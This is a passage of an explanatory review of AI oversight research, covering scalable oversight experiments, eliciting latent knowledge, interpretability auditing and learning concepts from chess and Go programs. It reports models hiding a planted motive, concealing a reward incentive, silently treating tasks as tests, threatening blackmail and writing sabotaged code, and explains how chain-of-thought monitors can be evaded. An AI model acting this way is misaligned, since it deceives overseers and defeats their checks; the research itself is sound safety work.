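*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a broader test, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The groups and the model often got different questions wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent.

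Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into parts and filled in those it was sure of. Overall accuracy changed little, reaching 61.7 per cent with the three answers and 64.5 per cent with the parts. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, and groups who saw its three answers only 20.6 per cent. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 questions in every 100, so unaided groups could have corrected it on about 13 of them and assisted groups on about seven. The drop with Gemini was similar.

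Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to isolate cause and effect, so differences between the raters may explain part of the drop. The drop does fit what Jain and colleagues found. One plausible reason for it is that raters were mostly reading over finished work on one set of questions, where Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the parts. People were also less likely to recognise dangerous plans when they had help. Their accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with one method and 84.9 per cent with the other.

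Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and raters, even the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI by confidence averaged 0.3 points below using whichever was better overall. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was fairly good at indicating when it might be wrong, but this seems to be rarer than one would like. However, Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped with a model's less than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other, so a person gives a more useful second opinion than another model does.

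### What happens as the gap widens

In all these experiments the AI was somewhere near human level. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the overseer falls further behind the AI. They used AI models as both the overseer and the overseen so that they could choose the size of the gap. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work as in chess, so a gap of 400 points means people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times in eleven.

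The models played four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent. The overseer had to identify the killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a backdoor hidden in a program, or keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company. Engels and colleagues rated each model separately for each role. They assumed that skill in a role stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. In the backdoor game, general ability helped attackers more than defenders.

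Engels and colleagues used these lines to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer has no advantage left and wins half the time. With one model in between, the overseer at each step has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 per cent of the time, so both steps succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points each, the overseer wins each step 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time because there are more steps that can fail.

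With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 in the backdoor game, 9.4 in the simulated escape and 51.7 in debate. Debate's figure is much higher because its judge chooses between two answers, so guessing at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, listening to the debate gave the judge almost no advantage over guessing.

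The decline as the gap grows is easier to believe than any particular percentage, and the percentages don't give the chance of controlling a real system. The lines come from models available by early 2025, and nobody knows whether they stay straight beyond that range. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but errors can carry from one step to the next, as in recursive reward modelling. The models were also role-playing, because Engels and colleagues had instructed them to deceive.

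It is unclear whether better assistants can offset this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics. Transluce, a research organisation, wants to give oversight the advantage by training assistants specifically for it, on large amounts of data about how AI systems fail. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Sarah Schwettmann described two of its tools. Docent reads records of what AI agents have done and turns a vague worry, such as a worry that a model flatters its users, into a detailed test. "Investigator agents" learn to find situations that trigger a given behaviour. One of them found that a chatbot would tell a user who seemed depressed to cut their own skin.

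People can see without help that this advice is terrible. The investigator searched through more conversations than people could read, and people judged what it found. Tools like this should be useful for as long as failures are rare but obvious. They protect less well against a flawed plan that would look sound to anyone who read it.

### When there is no answer key

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty sets of questions and kept eight. They required answer keys that were at least 90 per cent reliable and questions that the models they screened often got wrong. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude the questions people will most need help with, which are those that AI answers correctly more often than anyone who could write the key.

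In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14 percentage points after the model was trained. A developer with only those ratings would have concluded that the model had improved, but hidden tests showed that it hadn't. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related difficulty. If a system trained with scalable oversight seems to misbehave, the overseer has to decide whether it has made a mistake or has detected something she missed.

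The methods that worked best also relied on something the judge could check directly. Khan's judges had genuine quotations, and Jain's raters had web pages that somebody else had written. An AI system that reports a new result in biology may have no such source to cite. It could instead propose an experiment, which would help if people could run it and understand the outcome. Shi and colleagues expect assistants to need evidence, tests or checkable work as the gap grows.

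Planting errors solves part of the problem. McAleese and colleagues put a bug in a program and counted how often reviewers found it, so they didn't need a complete list of what was wrong with the program. Researchers could do the same with an AI-written plan for a flood barrier by changing one load calculation before engineers review it. But people can plant only the errors they think of, so a reviewer who catches all of them may still miss mistakes that only a much more capable designer would make.

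Mathematics could supply a harder test. The proof checker Lean has now confirmed proofs that few people can follow. Researchers could show judges a correct proof alongside an altered one that Lean rejects, and see whether an assistant helps them tell the two apart. The judges would face work beyond their own ability, and Lean's verdicts would provide a reliable answer key. Their scores wouldn't show how they would judge a barrier or a budget, but the test would at least go above the level of the experts in the sandwiching experiments.

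Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for questions about human preferences, on which they think people are more accurate than AI by definition. This protects the human role in evaluating outcomes, but it also means that nobody else can check their answers. Suppose a resident dislikes the flood barrier, talks to an AI assistant for an hour and then supports it. She may have learned that the beach will survive, or the assistant may have persuaded her without improving her understanding. Her approval would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the assistant told her.

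## Can people find out what an AI knows?

An assistant that discusses the flood barrier with a resident may have worked out more than it tells her. A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out internally but may not report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report this knowledge. A model can know something in this sense without having a mind. For example, it knows that a door is open if its internal numbers carry that information and its predictions depend on it.

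### A vault with a camera

In ARC's example, an AI system operates the doors and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. A planning program then searches for actions that lead to pictures people like.

Some plans keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and tape a photograph of it in front of the lens. The picture is the same in both cases, so the people choosing between the plans can't use it to tell whether the diamond is still there. To predict that picture correctly when there is a theft, the predictor may well have to work out what the thief does, so it can foresee that the diamond will be gone.

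Developers could add a reporter, a program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" To train it, people watch videos and answer the same question, and the training program adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. But two very different kinds of reporter would give matching answers. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

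If people label 10,000 videos correctly, both reporters score 10,000. If a photograph fooled the labellers in 20 of the videos, the direct translator answers "gone" in those cases, is marked wrong, and scores 9,980, while the human simulator still scores 10,000. Correcting the 20 labels would only restore the tie. Even perfect feedback that depends only on the answers can't guarantee an honest reporter, because the two reporters can agree on every training video and first disagree about a theft that no labeller could have spotted.

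### Two repairs and their counterexamples

ARC treats the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter and a "breaker" tries to construct a case where the method would fail.

The builder might give the labellers more time and AI assistants so that they notice subtler thefts. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a person with assistants. It would be right more often than one that simulates an unaided person, but would still miss any theft that the predictor can foresee and the assisted labellers can't. ARC expected most improvements of this kind to fail, so the builder looks for ways to penalise the reporter based on how it arrives at its answers.

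One such idea is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This should penalise a human simulator, which needs only what is visible on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample. A person watching a blurred video might put the chance of a theft at 10 per cent. A reporter that simulates this person can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "gone" one time in ten. Its answers are then unpredictable and sensitive to the predictor's state, but they contain no more information about the diamond. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, this reporter is also simpler, so training may well find it first.

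The AI may also have no concept of a diamond. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the predictor and the person as each having a network of linked variables, and direct translation as a map from one network to the other. The map is hardest to construct when the two sets of variables match poorly. If the predictor tracks only patterns of atoms, for example, no single variable in it means "the diamond is here", and somebody has to decide which patterns count as the diamond being there. Nobody knew how to construct such a map in general.

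Later work has mostly studied real models rather than the worst case. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that people still usually find out what a model has encoded by asking it in some form. Interpretability researchers examine the model's internal numbers instead, and several of their methods can now recover information missing from its answers.

### Probes and dictionaries

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can record all the activations exactly, but working out what they mean is difficult.

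A probe detects one property that the researcher chooses in advance. To build a probe for harmful text, she collects passages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. She then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful passages and low for harmless ones. Checking a new passage then takes very little computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than hand-picked parts of the model did. They also found that the hand-picked parts generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text.

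Probes depend on labels, so in the vault example they have the same problem as the reporter. If a person would think the diamond safe in every labelled video where it is safe, the probe may learn to detect either whether the diamond is safe or whether a person would think so.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A researcher trains a second network to rebuild each activation by adding a few entries from a very large dictionary, which the network learns during training, and penalises it for using many entries. A person or another model then looks at the passages where an entry is most active and gives it a name, such as "chocolate in recipes". The names are guesses, and the rebuilt activation never quite matches the original.

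A plausible name may also mean very little. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. An untrained copy of the network is an obvious first alternative.

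### Tracing one answer

Dictionaries list what is present in a model at a given moment. Researchers build an attribution graph to find out which entries produced an answer. They estimate how much a small change in each entry would alter the answer, then keep the strongest links and follow them back towards the input.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running some code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A graph of the model's internal activity showed that an entry for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. Its final answer drew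 on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had computed itself. So people know why Opus answered 491, which they couldn't have learned from the answer alone.

Changing an activation gives stronger evidence than observing it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds, for each word a model can say, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers then check which of these patterns are present. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test in which Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through its processing, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the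 same edit changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, he distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. The J-lens finds variables. It can show that the model represents "spider" and that the answer depends on this representation, but it reveals little about how the model got from webs to spiders.

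### From activations to sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. It uses two further copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The score is

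FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation),

where FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After a warm-up on summaries that another Claude model had written, the pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training took them to between 0.6 and 0.8, so a substantial part of the activation still doesn't get through.

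The reward is relevant to ARC's problem because no person has to judge whether a description is true. A verbaliser would gain nothing by writing what a human expects to read unless that helped to rebuild the activation. But a private code that rebuilt the activation equally well would earn the same reward as plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

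The descriptions still contain made-up details. One description, about a couplet on a rabbit, quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. A description's general theme is right more often than its details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. Researchers learned this by checking claims about the text against the text itself. They can't check claims about what the model is computing this way, so they look for other evidence to confirm them.

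People can sometimes find out what an AI knows. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found examples of this kind.

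### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can test whether such tools help an investigator by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. Marks and colleagues built a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed errors in the reward models that score chatbots' answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors while concealing that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering the motive behind the odd behaviour.

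In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the job to an AI agent with different sets of tools. Agents that could not see the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders turned up entries for particular quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its own training data included the documents about the invented study.

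This is a large relative improvement, but the success rate is still low. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 13 per cent of the time, 20 of them would all miss the motive only about 6 per cent of the time. But attempts with the same tool on the same model aren't independent, because they share the tool's blind spots. Earlier research had also shown which layer to read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but never the motive. Search worked even better when the agents had the right files. Agents given only the first-stage training documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

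The J-lens also had a clear success when Anthropic applied it to a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, when the output looked unremarkable, the patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of the model's response. Nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model.

### Are the model's own parts readable?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought a model's own parts were too hard to interpret. A neuron in an artificial network is a simple unit that produces one number. In a well-known early case, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they don't interfere. If so, people would have to separate the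 concepts before they could study the network.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence, including some he had helped to publish. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

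Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start with one idea and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated. Cammarata describes the percentages as rough because they depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as a single job.

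Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. This model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than comparing passages on similar subjects.

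Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the texts that activate it look unrelated even though its effect is the same each time. Facts are still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

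These findings remove one source of error, because people may be able to study a model directly instead of through a second network that only approximates it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and had used neurons to trace computations. Neurons can also help auditors. Shone and Dunlap used them to help uncover hidden behaviour in altered models, and to help show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared only to hide it.

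However, people may understand each part of a model and still not understand the whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the largest model, a person who spent one second on each neuron's description would need 79 hours for a single token. Attribution graphs can select the neurons that matter most for a particular answer, and AI agents can do much of the reading, but people then have to trust the selection and the agents.

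Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the techniques to carry over.

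### What a model writes while it reasons

Most people would find it easier to read a model's reasoning than its neurons. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are good evidence about the model's computation when the model needs them to reach its answer. If a problem takes 40 steps and the model can do only a few at a time internally, it has to write down partial results and read them back. Nanda expects models to depend on written steps when a task is near the limit of their ability. A supervisor reading those steps would see much of what produced the answer.

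A model can do shorter calculations without writing them down. Anthropic had Claude copy out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 "in its head". The J-lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", but Claude wrote only the sentence. A model's account of its own steps can also be wrong. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who contributed to the *External commentary*, cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They note that people, too, often invent accounts of their own mental processes.

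An AI's omissions matter most when they concern its supervisor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but also told it in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and adjusted the model's activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often.

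Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus treats a task as a test without writing that it is one. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never mentioned it in writing, and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming benchmark. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1 per cent. The rate exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. These percentages show where the suspicion is more common, but the researchers warn against reading them as the true rate.

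A blackmail test shows why people need to read what a model writes as well as descriptions of its activations. In the test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus's written responses mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test more often than the activation descriptions did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right beside the written suspicion produced descriptions that left it out.

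Researchers consider written reasoning a fragile way to monitor a model because developers could make it less informative without meaning to. Training usually rewards the final answer, so nothing ensures that the reasoning stays complete or even readable. If developers also penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, a model can earn the same reward by leaving out the suspicious part and behaving as before. Similarly, models trained on human approval have learned to write more convincing wrong answers. New model designs might also do more of their reasoning in activations and less in text. Developers can avoid teaching models to hide suspicious reasoning by not training on the reasoning they intend to monitor, but they then lose a convenient way to improve it.

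### Would anyone find a deceptive model?

One argument for interpretability is that a capable deceptive system could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but would have much more trouble disguising the computation behind its answers. Nanda once accepted this argument but now thinks that people who make it judge a system's answers by a stricter standard than evidence from its internals. He thinks neither will give people highly reliable protection against a superintelligent system without a major breakthrough.

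Nanda's main reason is that people would have to prove a negative. Suppose auditors examine the vault's predictor and find no sign of a plan to fool the camera. There may be no plan, or the plan may lie in the part of the activation that the tool fails to reconstruct. The auditors have no correct account of the model to check against, so they can't tell whether they have explained enough of it, or whether enough means 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent. Nanda also suspects that models contain a long tail of half-learned rules that no tidy explanation covers, and that a clever enough system could learn to compute in ways existing tools can't read.

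Cammarata's findings partly address this problem. If most neurons have one main job at every size, auditors can search the network itself instead of an approximation that may have lost something. Inspecting every neuron in a model is also less far-fetched now that agents have written Goodfire's descriptions. Nanda leaves a similar possibility open, saying he can't predict what a very large number of AI researchers would achieve by working on interpretability. But a harmful plan could consist entirely of neurons with innocent jobs, just as a forged letter consists of ordinary words. Auditors would have to recognise the combination, and the evidence on single neurons doesn't show that they could.

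Nanda's doubts about proving that a model is safe seem well founded, but the case for using interpretability tools to find particular faults has become much stronger, and he agrees that they are useful for this. He expected the J-lens to suggest explanations that an auditor might not have thought of, but also to raise many false alarms and miss some important things. In July 2026 he wrote that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything important. He recommends layers of imperfect checks. For example, a probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a model that reads the full reasoning.

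An experiment by Anthropic shows how internal and external checks can support each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in one version of the blackmail scenario, but the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers switched off the internal patterns linked to being tested and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. The original result was weaker evidence of good behaviour than it had seemed, and nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone.

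### The model's answer and the world

Most of these methods explain why a model gave an answer, but a person watching the vault wants to know what is happening to the diamond. Internal evidence can sometimes provide information about the world too. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the J-lens showed the protein's biological function, which appeared nowhere in the text. A biologist who didn't recognise the sequence would have learned about the protein as well as about Claude.

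She would also have had to check it, since a model's internal state can be wrong. The version of Opus that answered in Russian had treated users as Russian speakers because of misleading cues. The descriptions of its activations accurately reported what the model represented, which was false. In the arithmetic test, people knew that 491 was correct. If they hadn't, they could have concluded that something was wrong from finding 491 inside the model and 492 in the tool's output, but they couldn't have determined which number to believe.

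To learn a fact about the world from a model's activations, people need evidence that they have read the model correctly and that the model is right. They can test their reading by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. They can check whether the model is right by, for example, looking at its record on similar questions or running an experiment. In the vault example, an honest reporter would give them the predictor's best judgement about the diamond, but that judgement could be wrong, so someone might still have to open the vault and look.

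Both steps are easiest when the model's concepts have human names. The J-lens can show only words in the model's vocabulary, and Nanda doubts that these correspond neatly to its concepts. For example, a model that reads and writes one digit at a time may still have an internal pattern for the number twenty-two. Suppose an AI system judged the condition of a flood barrier by a quantity that no engineer had defined. If the lens showed "crack", "salt" and "soon", the engineers would know that the system had detected something, but they would have to learn the concept before they could say what it was.

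## Can people learn concepts that an AI discovered?

Chess and Go players already learn new concepts from AI systems, as engineers might have to. Programs play both games far better than people, and some of their ideas were not part of human theory. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 broke rules that Go players learn very young. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that players were so shocked they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. The move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

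People can copy a move without understanding it, but someone who has learned the concept behind it can also use that concept in positions that nobody has shown her.

### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

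The researchers first checked that AlphaZero's games contained something that grandmasters' games did not. They ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions of internal activity that each set produced. In one late layer, the grandmasters' games produced 7,857 and AlphaZero's games produced 8,269.

Like a probe, a concept in this study is a list of weights on the network's activations. But nobody can label examples of an unknown idea, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. If a concept motivates the plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They therefore looked for the weights *v* that

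minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v*·*z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line, *z*⁻ for those along a rejected line, and *v*·*z* for how strongly the concept is present. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small sets most weights to zero, which removes parts that the concept doesn't need. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

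Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker, so the two differed only in what AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the resulting concepts were useless, because they applied to a single position or repeated something players already knew. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages:

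1. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others it had not seen. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
2. They tested whether the concept was new. They tried to rebuild its weights from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This stage removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

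At these rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both tests. "New" here means missing from a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already have known some of these ideas but not had a chance to play them.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the move sequences AlphaZero chose for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

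All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square. It first used the bishop to attack from further up the board, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away. That pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. White could then give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six, and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. After the lesson, his score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

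The evidence is encouraging but thin. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of those ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the lesson may have just prompted players to look for stranger moves. To test for a similar effect in the AI student, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. They did not report a comparison group of grandmasters. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not success in real games.

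The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. It was possible to explain a particular move in ordinary chess terms, such as which square it protected and which advance it prepared, but hard to say what united the puzzles for one concept. Schut and colleagues described one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warned that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters had begun to use these concepts before anyone could describe them well. That may be enough to win a game, but an engineer who recognised a failing flood barrier in this way would have trouble explaining to the residents why they should leave.

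### Insight and imitation in Go

Go offers much more data, because thousands of professionals have trained with superhuman programs since 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Each move's score was 100 minus that reduction in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's gave 55 scored 97.

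The scores changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before AI, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than a comparable familiar move. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1, even though familiar moves had improved too.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would be of little use:

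- About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved by a similar amount.
- Play improved well after move 20, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence never recorded before.
- Players responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would have run out.

They conclude that memorisation "cannot be the sole explanation". This careful conclusion leaves room for a good deal of imitation. For example, a player might memorise local patterns and reuse them on an unfamiliar board, and these tests would count that as something other than copying. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves and found that play improved most early in the game, and that players came to agree more with the program's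 suggestions. Memorising helps most in openings, but players are also most uncertain then, so advice of any kind should help more.

The programs seem to have caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while other players did. The review also reports that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Players evidently needed a program they could use to analyze their own positions, since play had not improved much after AlphaGo's victory the year before.

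Copying was common in Go long before computers. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a respectable opening move that disappeared from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996. Beheim analysed 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. But he concentrated on the first two moves, and most of what players learned from programs would show up later in the game.

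In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how much the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another across the whole board. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each area, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions shifted together. From many trials, they built a network of links between groups of stones and disputed areas. They defined the position's "tension" as the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many parts are strongly linked. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others.

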